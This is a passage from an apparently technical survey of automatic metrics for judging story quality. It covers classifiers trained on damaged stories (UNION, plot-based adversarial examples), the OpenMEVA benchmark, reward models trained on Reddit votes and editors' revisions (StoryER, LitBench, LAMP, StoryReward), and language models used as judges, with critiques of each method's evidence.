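Guan and Huang analysed 381 faulty machine-written stories based on ROCStories to decide how to damage stories. Seven annotators labelled the errors in each. Conflicting logic affected 67.5% of the stories, poor coherence 56.2%, chaotic scenes 50.4% and repeated plots 44.1%. Poor coherence here means unrelated things turn up in an otherwise reasonable plot. About three quarters of the stories had more than one type of error.

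The program imitates these errors with four techniques:

| Technique | Probability | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 10% | Repeats up to four consecutive words, or repeats a sentence in place of the next one |
| Substitution | 30% | Replaces 15% of the keywords, using opposites where it can, or swaps in a sentence from another story |
| Reordering | 40% | Puts the sentences in a random order |
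| Negation | 20% | Adds or removes words such as "not" |

For each story, the program first randomly picks how many techniques to use: one (50% probability), two (20%), three (20%) or all four (10%). It then draws that many different techniques using the probabilities in the table. On average, it applies 1.9 techniques per story.

In Guan and Huang's example, which begins "Ken was out jogging one morning", the program applies all four:

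| Original sentence | Damaged version | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The weather was crisp and cool. | The weather was crisp and cool and cool. | Repetition |
| Ken felt good and energetic. | Ken felt bad and energetic. | Substitution |
| He decided to keep jogging longer than normal. | Unchanged, but now the last sentence | Reordering |
| Ken went several more miles out of his way. | Ken did not go several more miles out of his way. | Negation, and moved up one place |

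UNION is a version of BERT, a language model that Google trained on large amounts of text. BERT produces a vector for each word and one for the whole text. Guan and Huang added a layer that turns the whole-text vector into the UNION score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the story is an undamaged human one.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-y\log \hat{y} - (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})}_{\text{classification}} \; + \; \lambda \underbrace{\left(-\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\log P(r_i \mid s)\right)}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

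The label $y$ is 1 for an original story and 0 for a damaged one, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's score. If the model gives the damaged Ken story a score of 0.9, the classification loss is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3. If the score is 0.1, the loss is about 0.1.

The reconstruction loss comes from a second task, in which the model predicts the original word $r_i$ at each of the $p$ word positions in the story $s$. In Ken's second sentence, for instance, it should predict "good" where the damaged version has "bad". This shows the model where the damage is, which a single label for the whole story can't do. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, so classification remains the main task. Without reconstruction, UNION's Spearman correlation with readers' ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.40 on ROCStories.

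### UNION's agreement with readers

Guan and Huang tested UNION on the rated machine-written stories that exposed the weakness of BLEU and MoverScore. The Spearman correlations were as follows:

| Metric | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| MoverScore | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Perplexity, with the sign reversed | 0.23 | -0.05 |
| BLEURT, trained on ratings | 0.24 | 0.16 |
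| UNION | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| UNION, trained on the other collection | 0.25 | 0.29 |

UNION was clearly the best of these metrics, even though it was trained without ratings. The comparison with BLEURT shows how much a large supply of labels that don't require human raters can help, but it doesn't show that damaged stories are better training data than ratings, because BLEURT was trained on only 400 rated stories based on ROCStories and 200 from WritingPrompts.

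The last row shows that UNION lost between a third and a half of its correlation when it had trained on the other collection. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to one kind of story, even though the same techniques were used to damage stories from both.

The ROCStories test may also have favoured UNION. Of the 400 test stories, 381 were unreasonable, the same number as in the error analysis. If these are the same stories, Guan and Huang chose their damage techniques after seeing the errors in the test set. Because only 19 stories were reasonable, the test mainly measured whether UNION could rank bad stories.

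UNION made confident mistakes in both directions. One story describes a successful lawyer who has no degree and finally decides to major in philosophy. Readers gave it 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but UNION gave it 1.00. Another story is about a woman who burns herself on a pot and becomes more careful. Readers gave it 0.86, but UNION gave it 0.00. Guan and Huang suggest that UNION may score good stories too low because some of its training examples are mislabelled, since some damaged stories still make sense. For example, a story about a volunteer firefighter makes sense whether he takes a first responder's course before or after his other training, but if the program swaps the sentences describing them, it labels the result a bad story.

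### Damaging the plot instead of the text

Damage to the text can also be too easy to spot. Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation*, describe a story in which Jenny goes fishing, catches nothing and goes home disappointed. UNION's techniques damage it by inserting a sentence about the workout programme of someone called Jim. A classifier can learn to detect such a sentence without learning much about plots, and newer generators rarely make errors this crude.

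Ghazarian and colleagues therefore damaged an outline of the story and had a language model write a new story from it. In the ROCStories version, a few keywords represent each sentence. A program changes 15% of the outline in two to four of these ways:

- It reverses events that normally follow each other, such as working and getting paid.
- It puts contradictory ideas side by side.
- It repeats parts of the outline in other places.
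- It inserts keywords from unrelated stories.

The language model BART then turns the outline into prose, fitting in the odd elements as well as it can. In the new version of the fishing story, Tasha offers to buy Jenny some fish, but Jenny brings worms and a chair, decides to play with them, gets wet and goes home disappointed. Every sentence is readable, but the events don't follow logically from one another.

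Adversarial filtering then selects the bad stories that are hardest to recognise. The researchers generated six bad stories for each human story. They trained a classifier on part of the data, used it to find easy examples in the rest, and replaced these with candidates that the classifier was less likely to recognise as bad. After several rounds, they kept three bad stories for each human one.

To compare the kinds of damage, they trained the same type of classifier on each and tested it on 300 stories per collection, with five readers for each story. The Spearman correlations with readers' ratings of plausibility were:

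| Training data | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences swapped in | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Keywords replaced by opposites | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| UNION's mixture of damage | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Damaged plots | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Damaged plots, filtered | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The original UNION model, retrained on 30% of each collection, reached only 0.22 and 0.19. Since a newer classifier did much better with UNION's method of damaging stories, the choice of model mattered as well as the kind of damage. The filtered ROCStories data was also twice as large as the unfiltered data, so filtering may not explain all of the last improvement.

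The figure of 0.74 needs more caution, because a classifier could get a high correlation by recognising machine prose. In training, people had written all the good stories and BART all the bad ones, and the test stories were half by people and half by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. This shortcut would have been especially useful on WritingPrompts, where GPT-2's long stories were easy to tell from human ones. Guan and Huang had tried to avoid it by making their bad examples from human text, and they tested UNION only on machine-written stories.

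Classifiers trained on damaged plots did transfer better between collections. One trained on filtered plots from ROCStories scored 0.60 on WritingPrompts, compared with 0.17 for one trained on UNION's damage. When trained on WritingPrompts and tested on ROCStories, they scored 0.26 and 0.12.

### Testing one error at a time

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built the *OpenMEVA* benchmark to test which errors a metric can recognise, since an overall correlation does not show this. The first part contains 2,000 machine-written stories with five human ratings each. The second contains human-written stories, each with a single type of damage, so that researchers can measure a metric's response to each type of error separately.

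UNION's scores had a Pearson correlation with readers' ratings of 0.41 on ROCStories and 0.33 on WritingPrompts. The correlations were lower when each of the five generators was examined separately, ranging from 0.10 to 0.32 on ROCStories and from 0.02 to 0.15 on WritingPrompts. Much of UNION's overall success therefore came from giving higher scores to the better generators, and it was of little use for choosing between two stories by the same generator.

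The readers' ratings also have a weakness, because Guan and colleagues filtered them by score. They rejected a worker's ratings if the worker gave the human story in a set less than 4 out of 5 or gave a deliberately damaged story more than 2. This removed careless workers, but probably also some who honestly disliked a particular Reddit story. The rule discarded 75% of the assignments for WritingPrompts.

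The tests of single errors gave the clearest evidence of what UNION had learned. In the next table, a higher number means the metric was better at telling intact stories from damaged ones. The perplexity scores, again with the sign reversed, come from a GPT-2 model that the researchers trained further on ordinary stories from the same collection.

| Damage | ROCStories: UNION | ROCStories: perplexity | WritingPrompts: UNION | WritingPrompts: perplexity |
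|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words or sentence | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.23 | -0.05 |
| Sentence repeated in other words | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Characters' roles mixed up | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Violation of common sense | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Opposites or changed negation | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Unrelated words or sentence | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
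| Events in the wrong order | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

UNION had a large advantage only for repetition. For the other errors, a formula not trained to recognise bad stories did about as well, and it did better on the order of events in longer stories. This is surprising because reordering was the most common damage in UNION's training, and removing it hurt UNION's agreement with readers more than removing any other technique. One possible explanation is that UNION trained on complete shuffles, which leave obvious breaks between sentences, whereas OpenMEVA swaps only two events or changes "after" to "before".

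UNION was also very sensitive to changes that hardly affect a story, and far more sensitive to a few typos than to reversed cause and effect. When Guan and colleagues added typos to fewer than 2% of the words in human-written ROCStories texts, the correlation between UNION's scores and the presence of errors was 0.60.

### Why a faultless story can still be bad

Better training might fix these failures, but metrics like UNION have a deeper limitation, which is that every intact human story gets the same training label, whether it is brilliant or forgettable. An invented story might read, "Ana woke at seven. She made tea. She drank it by the window. She washed the cup. Then she caught the bus." Nothing is repeated, contradictory or out of order, so nothing in it should lead a classifier trained only to detect damage to give it a low score. ROCStories even supplies thousands of similarly ordinary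 stories as examples of good writing.

OpenMEVA couldn't reveal this problem, because its human raters weren't asked how interesting a story was either. Guan and colleagues told workers to deduct points for repetition, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes. They left out interest because earlier research had found that ratings of different aspects tend to be highly correlated.

That reasoning becomes weaker as stories improve. In Sagarkar and colleagues' data, relevance and interest had a correlation of 0.59 for sentences by neural networks but only 0.44 for the original human sentences. Nonsensical sentences are neither relevant nor interesting, but sentences that make sense can still differ a lot in interest. A metric that detects nonsense was therefore fairly useful in 2020, when only 19 of 400 machine stories were reasonable, but it is much less useful for choosing between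 two competent stories.

The method could also penalize deliberate choices. If a story begins with a funeral and then goes back to the dead woman's childhood, a program that treats every change of order as damage would count this as a fault. Neither UNION's tests nor OpenMEVA's include deliberate flashbacks, so the size of the problem is unknown. UNION may not even penalize such stories, because it judges the order of events poorly. A refrain is probably at greater risk, because repetition is the error that UNION detects best. Paradox is probably at greater risk too. A professional writer in Saakyan and colleagues' study praised the line "Even when you're here, you're not here", which looks much like the output of a program that inserts "not" at random.

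### Later uses of damaged stories

Later metrics used damage in more limited ways. Yang and Jin describe DeltaScore, which needs no training on damaged stories. It damages the story it is scoring and measures how far this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the text. It assumes that damage hurts a good story more than a bad one, just as a typo stands out more in fluent prose. Different kinds of damage can test different aspects of a story, but the method still assumes that a small, known change can spoil a story's quality.

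Another metric in Yang and Jin's survey, by Maimon and Tsarfaty, uses both damaged text and human ratings. The model first learns to put shuffled sentences back in order and to spot irrelevant ones, then trains on human ratings of coherence. The preliminary tasks improved its results, which suggests that damaged text works best as preparation for learning from human ratings.

Newer training data still uses the idea of making a better and a worse version of the same story. The reward model StoryReward, for example, learns from rewritten stories. Two versions of one story share a premise, so a model can't choose between them by subject alone. But a rewrite can carry traces of the program that wrote it, as the stories made from damaged plots did, and a model may learn to recognise those traces. Readers still have to confirm that the version labelled worse is in fact worse.

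## Reward models trained on readers' votes and editors' changes

To choose between two competent stories, a metric needs to learn from comparisons between texts that both make sense. Researchers have trained reward models on many such comparisons from Reddit users' votes on stories, and on a smaller number from professional writers paid to improve weak paragraphs.

### Votes and aspect ratings in StoryER

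In *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) trained the forerunner of these models on both votes and aspect ratings. They paired WritingPrompts stories that had at least 50 upvotes with stories for the same prompt that had zero or fewer. They kept only stories of 200 to 800 words, which gave 116,971 pairs from 63,929 stories.

Vote totals don't show why readers liked a story, so Chen and colleagues also collected ratings of ten aspects. They identified the aspects using a program that groups words that tend to occur together in readers' comments. Five concern craft: the opening, middle, ending, characters and scene description. The other five are whether a story is touching, sad, frightening, funny or novel. Crowd workers chose three to five aspects for each story, rated them from 1 to 5 and wrote a comment on each. The researchers added existing Reddit comments that a program had sorted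 by aspect and rated in the same way, for a total of 45,948 ratings with comments.

The model gives each story an overall score between 0 and 1, along with aspect ratings and comments. Training for the overall score minimises a margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; s_{\text{low}} - s_{\text{high}} + 0.3)$$

If the upvoted story scores 0.6 and the other 0.5, the loss is 0.2. Once the upvoted story is ahead by 0.3, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training.

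On 22,887 test pairs from new prompts, StoryER picked the upvoted story 73.9% of the time. Perplexity reached 61.8%, while UNION (48.7%) and the metric that Ghazarian and colleagues trained on damaged plots (53.1%) were close to chance. Without the aspect ratings and comments, StoryER's accuracy fell to 71.1%, so the extra data helped, even though the model was bad at predicting the ratings themselves (a rank correlation of 0.25).

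The model learned little about coherence from votes, because few human-written stories are incoherent. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.19 with coherence ratings of machine-written stories. When Chen and colleagues added damaged stories to the training data, as a third group ranked below the unpopular ones, the correlation rose to 0.75 and accuracy on the vote pairs fell to 70.4%. One model can apparently have most of both abilities, predicting votes and judging coherence.

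More worryingly, StoryER scored other kinds of fiction lower than unpopular WritingPrompts stories. Fairy tales averaged 0.23 and extracts from a large collection of books 0.29, compared with 0.35 for the unpopular stories. Chen and colleagues think the difference in style misled the model. It had learned what wins votes on one forum, and votes only partly reflect how good a story is.

### How the Bradley-Terry loss turns choices into scores

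Many later reward models use a different loss, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The model gives each story a score $r$, which can be any number. The probability that readers prefer story A to story B then depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice readers actually made:

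$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Modelled preference for the chosen story | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1.27 | 78% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| -1.27 | 22% | 1.52 |
| -3.00 | 5% | 3.05 |

A confident mistake raises the loss far more than a confident success lowers it, which discourages exaggerated score gaps when the labels are noisy. If readers prefer one kind of story to another 78% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.27, where it is 0.53. Widening the gap to 3 raises the average to 0.71, because the loss on the other 22% of pairs grows so much. A well-trained model's score gaps therefore also reflect its confidence. StoryER's margin loss lacks this property, because with noisy labels its average is lowest at a gap of 0.3 whether the majority is 55% or 95%.

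Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 6.27 and 5 mean the same as 1.27 and 0. If every training pair shares a prompt, training does not establish how stories for different prompts compare, so a ghost story that scores 2 is not necessarily better than a heist story that scores 1.

A generative reward model reads two stories at once, labelled A and B, and writes the letter of the better one. Training raises the probability of the correct letter. The model can compare the stories directly, for example by detecting that both use the same twist, but it produces no score for a single story. To find the best of 16 stories, a scoring model reads each story once, while a generative model needs 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 120 to compare every pair. Its choices can also be circular, with story X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. It may also learn to favour whichever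 story comes first, so researchers shuffle the order.

### How LitBench filters Reddit votes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on WritingPrompts stories. They first tried to remove the effect on votes of factors unrelated to the writing.

| Filter | Rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Both stories have at least 10 upvotes, and the totals differ by at least 25% | Small totals and small differences are mostly chance |
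| Timing | The story with more votes appeared later | Earlier stories have longer to collect votes |
| Length | Winners are shorter than losers as often as they are longer | Before this step, the longer story won 65% of the pairs |

With the timing filter, Fein and colleagues keep a pair of stories only if the later one got more votes. If a story posted at noon gets 300 votes and one posted at three o'clock gets 100, the head start might explain the difference, so they discard the pair. If the later story gets the 300 votes, they keep the pair, because that story won despite having less time to collect votes.

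The length filter sorted pairs into 100 groups by the difference in length, then deleted pairs until, for example, winners about 200 words longer than the loser were as common as winners about 200 words shorter. A model can't do well on these pairs just by choosing the longer story. Stories under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens were also removed.

The result is 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later stories. Some labels are still doubtful. A story with 14 votes can be labeled better than one with 10, but 24 voters choosing at random between the two would produce a gap at least that wide 54% of the time. Many losing stories have close to the minimum of 10 votes, so some pairs probably have no real winner, and no metric could get every pair right.

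To test the filters, Fein and colleagues trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on less selective data. With 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to timing, accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs chosen with regard to timing but not length, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly favoured longer stories. Both models did worse than one trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs, though they had about 9 and 23 times as much data.

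This is good evidence that careless use of votes teaches a model the wrong things. It is weaker evidence that the filters isolate good writing, because the test pairs went through the same filters, and a model usually has an advantage when its training and test data were selected in the same way.

The remaining votes partly reflect taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a joke, while many losers felt dry or had too many characters. In the winning story for the prompt "In 50 words or fewer, write a story with a twist ending", a singer bows to thunderous applause, then pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. The losing story ends with Satan smearing God's blood on the walls of an asylum. The losing stories were not generally ungrammatical or incoherent.

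The researchers also reduced each pair to 32 interpretable features, and a simple model using only these picked the winner 61.2% of the time. Jokes about storytelling itself and a protagonist's inner thoughts counted in a story's favour. The largest weight was a negative one for sustained first-person narration. Plenty of good fiction is in the first person, so a metric trained on these votes may have learned a preference particular to the forum.

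### From Reddit votes to new AI stories

The best Bradley-Terry model, built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. The best generative model did almost as well, although a version that wrote out reasons first did worse. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is under two points, so the five-point difference is not due to chance.

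Training helped small models most. A Llama model of the same size, used as a judge without this training, got only 58%. The comparison with Claude is less clear-cut. Some of Fein and colleagues' instructions asked the judges to predict Reddit votes, but no instruction can convey as much about a forum's taste as 43,827 examples. The judges also date from early 2025, and a current model might match the trained models.

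LitBench contains stories posted by Reddit users, but developers usually want to score machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and scored them with the Bradley-Terry model. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowd workers compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

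Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model works on new stories, but they give no margin of error in the text. A rough one is easy to calculate. Forty prompts with about 11.5 raters each make 460 judgements. They are not independent, since everyone who rates a pair reads the same two stories. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the choices of two such raters, the 460 judgements carry as much information as

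$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{460}{1 + (11.5 - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| How often two raters of a pair agree | $\rho$ | Effective judgements | 95% interval for the 56.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half the time | 0 | 460 | 52% to 61% |
| About 55% | 0.1 | 224 | 50% to 63% |
| About 60% | 0.2 | 148 | 48% to 64% |

If raters agree even slightly, the result is hard to distinguish from guessing. More agreement would widen the interval further, as would accounting for each of the 46 workers having judged about ten pairs.

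The 56.4% and the 78% aren't directly comparable. Raters of the same pair disagree with each other, so even a perfect metric would match fewer than 100% of their individual choices, whereas each Reddit label sums up many votes. Still, the test should have been easy, because the model had 64 stories to choose from and only had to tell its best from its worst. Stories by one or two language models may differ much less than stories by different people, or in ways that Reddit voters never had to judge. In an earlier version, released in 2025, Fein and colleagues reported a split of 57% to 41% and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance, so the task was hard for the best judge too.

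### What professional editors change

Preference pairs can also come from edits. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professional writers improve AI text and paired each edited version with the original.

The researchers began with published paragraphs, about 80% of them from fiction in *The New Yorker* and the rest from travel, food and other non-fiction. For each paragraph, GPT-4o wrote a question that could have prompted it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each answered a third of the questions in about 200 words, with instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

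Eight writers edited 200 of the answers and described each problem in their own words, which produced 50 labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward word choice and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers, recruited through university creative writing programmes, then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs. They marked only ten edits as "other". The researchers paid $100 for every 25 paragraphs, or $4 per preference pair.

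The writers also rated each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. One writer edited an AI paragraph about someone waiting in a car in heavy rain, cutting a phrase about the rain drumming out a rhythm, among other changes. The paragraph's rating, adjusted for differences between raters, rose from 3.3 to 7.0. The writers were rating their own edits, so they may have overstated some of the improvement. But when other experts compared the versions, they generally preferred the writers' edits to automatic ones, and the automatic edits to the originals.

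This collection, called LAMP, covers paragraphs and includes non-fiction. A model trained on it learns about prose style and almost nothing about plot.

### Training on edited paragraphs

A later version of LAMP has 1,282 pairs, and Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,000 of them to train Writing Quality Reward Models in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. In pairwise training, the model receives both versions of a text and learns to pick the edited one. In scalar training, it receives one version and learns to predict its rating, using a squared-error loss like ADEM's.

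The best model combined the two methods. It was built on ModernBERT, a descendant of the BERT model behind UNION, and beat versions of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements from five collections, against baselines that included prompted judges such as GPT-4o. Another baseline was Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which does not measure quality and picked whichever text looked less like AI.

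| Collection | What it compares | Reward model | AI detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | *New Yorker* authors and AI versions of their paragraphs | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| LAMP test set | AI paragraphs before and after editing | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | Well-known authors and students imitating them | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
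| LM Arena | Pairs of chatbot answers, judged by users | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The detector averaged 65.0%, higher than every prompted judge, including OpenAI's o3 at 64.3%. This reflects the benchmark's design more than the detector's ability to judge writing. In the Synthetic Mirror collection, the human text is always the right answer, and no reader checked whether it was better. Without that collection, the detector's average falls to 56.2% and the reward model's to 67.9%.

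The remaining gap of nearly 12 points shows that the reward model learned more than whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Style Mimic is the clearest case, because people wrote both texts in each pair, though its labels rest on the assumption that the well-known author always writes better than the student. The model did no better than guessing on LM Arena, which has the broadest range of raters.

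### Nine writers check the scores

A separate experiment with human readers gives stronger evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, an editing model trained on LAMP produced 20 revisions. The researchers discarded revisions that the reward model scored below the draft. Three writers from a group of nine professionals then ranked each draft alongside a randomly chosen remaining revision and the revision with the highest score.

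The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for a random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the benefit came from choosing among the revisions, since a random one ranked only slightly better than the draft. In one example, the draft was a sentimental account of a father reading his child's first novel. It scored 3.30, a random revision scored 4.43, and the highest-scoring revision, which was also the shortest, scored 6.84. The writers ranked the three versions in the same order.

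Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, rising to 72.2% when the two scores differed by more than a point. For individual writers, agreement was 55% when the scores differed by half a point or less and 80% when they differed by more than 3 points. A developer can therefore reasonably act on a large gap but should ignore a small one. All the texts were written by AI, so recognising human authorship could not have raised the agreement.

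However, the nine writers came from the same kind of university programme as LAMP's editors. The experiment shows that the model learned this group's taste well enough to apply it to new text, but other readers may not share the group's dislike of ornate prose.

### StoryReward's four sources of pairs

Training data can also combine votes and edits with comparisons made by a program. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained StoryReward on what they describe as roughly 100,000 pairs (93,729 in their statistics). The stories average 2,802 words, about five times the length of LitBench's. Many come from Douban, a Chinese website, so StoryReward is one of the few story metrics not limited to English.

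| Source | Pairs | Preferred version | Rejected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human stories of a similar kind, with a shared premise written by GPT-4o | About 6,000 | The one with more readers | The one with fewer readers |
| A human story and a rewrite | About 30,000 | The original | A language model's rewrite |
| Two AI continuations of a human story | About 10,000 | By a model that had seen the human continuation | By a model that had not |
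| Two AI stories for one premise | The rest, about 48,000 | A language model's choice, or the larger model's story | The other story |

Only the first row, about 6% of the pairs, reflects what readers did, and Xia and colleagues don't describe a filter for timing like LitBench's. About half of the pairs contain no human writing or judgement. Other developers have also started to replace readers with models. The preference data in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, come largely from votes by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the models mostly agreed.

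To test StoryReward, Xia and colleagues built StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 sets of four stories. A metric has to pick the best story in each set, so guessing would score 25%. The best version of StoryReward, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 75.0%. The best earlier system, GPT-4o as a prompted judge, scored 66.3%, and the best earlier reward model scored only 49.7%. The base model mattered a lot, since a version built on Llama scored 61.4%, below GPT-4o.

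The labeling method depended on whether a set included a human story. In 624 sets, all four stories are by AI, and four language models ranked them. In 230 of these sets, the models' rankings differed strongly, so human annotators ranked the stories themselves. In the other 394, annotators only checked the models' combined ranking, which was kept if they couldn't decide. The remaining 509 sets contain one human story from WritingPrompts and three by AI. For these, annotators only had to confirm that the human story was the best, and the researchers dropped 91 sets in which the annotators were unsure.

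### Is the human version always better?

The labels for the 30,000 rewrites, the largest group of pairs based on human writing, depend on the human original being better. Xia and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 samples. Even if all 20 checks succeeded, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, or about 4,200 wrong labels. They also used 20 samples to check the assumption behind the continuations.

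The instructions for the rewrites make the assumption look riskier. Some, such as changing only the final scene, should make a story worse. Others call for more evocative and poetic prose, or for richer inner conflict. A language model that follows such an instruction well might improve the story, but the rewrite would still count as worse in the training data. The assumption also conflicts with experiments like the one at Villanova, in which readers rated AI stories at least as highly as human ones.

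When the human text wins every pair, a model can learn to recognise human authorship instead of quality, as it could with the damaged plots. Xia and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they first used the real human continuations as the preferred texts. The resulting model scored under 30% on StoryRMB, and they suspect that it had learned superficial clues. Those clues must have been narrower than human authorship, because a perfect detector of human authorship would have scored about 59%, getting all 509 sets with a human story right and a quarter of the others by luck. That would beat every earlier reward model in the study without any knowledge of what makes a story good.

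StoryReward's 75.0% accuracy is well above 59%, so telling human from AI stories can't explain all of it, though it may explain some. Xia and colleagues found that StoryReward did relatively well on the sets with a human story and lagged on those with only AI stories. Its accuracy fell to 69.9% when they replaced the rewrites with AI pairs. Replacing any other source reduced accuracy less, but the rewrites were also the largest source they tested. The stories StoryReward picked mixed very short and very long sentences more than the correct answers did, especially when it picked wrongly. Varied sentence length is typical of human prose, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use it as a stand-in for quality.

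The AI-only sets have the opposite problem, since their labels depend so much on language models. Xia and colleagues also tried a standard method, having a prompted language model score each story. It found the right answer in 94% of the AI-only sets but only 54% of those with a human story. If those figures cover the whole benchmark, they average about 76%, slightly better than StoryReward. The prompted model may do so well on the AI-only sets because other prompted models helped choose the answers.

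The benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret, and the best evidence for StoryReward comes from another test. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked each set of 16, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. StoryReward and several other reward models each picked one story per set. The annotators had ranked StoryReward's pick below the other model's in fewer than 30% of the head-to-head comparisons.

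Every story in this test came from the same language model and people did the ranking, so neither shortcut could have produced the result. But the reward models used for comparison had already done badly on stories. Xia and colleagues compare the picks only with each other, and picking a better story than a weak reward model does is much easier than picking the one the annotators liked best.

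## Language models as judges of several aspects

A reward model needs thousands of labelled pairs, but a general language model can score a story from a written description of the quality to be judged. With a new description, the same model can judge surprise instead of coherence. However, the scores depend heavily on how the developer asks for them, and a model can score stories very consistently without agreeing much with readers.

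### From a rubric to a score

A rubric is a description that defines an aspect and often the meaning of each mark. In HANNA's rubric for surprise, for example, a 2 means the ending was easy to predict after a few sentences, and a 5 means it was surprising even though the story contained enough clues. A 1 covers both endings that were obvious from the start and endings that make no sense, so a 1 doesn't show a writer which problem to fix.

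Developers often send a separate prompt for each aspect, as Tutone and colleagues did to keep the marks from being too similar. This takes more computation, since judging six aspects of 1,000 stories requires 6,000 requests, each containing a whole story.

Whole-number marks also produce many ties. G-Eval, a method that Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on summaries and dialogue, reduces them by using the probabilities behind the mark. Before a language model writes a digit, it gives every possible digit a probability. G-Eval weights each mark by its probability:

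$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot p(i)$$

Here are two invented stories for which the most likely mark is 4:

| Mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0% | 5% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 3.75 |
| Story B | 0% | 2% | 8% | 55% | 35% | 4.23 |

Simply taking the likeliest mark would make the stories equal, while the weighted scores put B ahead by about half a point.

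Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, but a developer can estimate them by asking the same question many times with random sampling turned on. If 20 answers for story A contain one 2, five 3s, twelve 4s and two 5s, their average is also 3.75. An average of 20 answers would typically miss the true weighted score by about 0.16, so small differences between stories remain uncertain. Repeated sampling is also the better choice for models that write out their reasoning first, because the reasoning often determines the score before the model writes it.

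In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two stories and picks the better one. Some models favour whichever story comes first, and others whichever comes second, so careful developers run each comparison twice, once in each order. A story wins if the judge picks it both times, but if the judge picks the same position both times, the order decided the result and the fair outcome is a tie.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) combines this procedure with the 14 tests from *Art or Artifice?*. For each test, the judge compares a story with a reference story on a scale from -2 (significantly worse) to +2 (significantly better), once in each order. The story passes if its average score is above a cutoff. The reference is a standard of quality, so a story doesn't have to resemble it to do well, as it would with BLEU.

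### Single stories and whole systems

*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) tested four language models as judges of the 1,056 HANNA stories: three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Each judge rated every story on HANNA's six aspects, with four prompts and three attempts per prompt. The judges are now several generations old, as are most of the stories, which came from systems of GPT-2's era.

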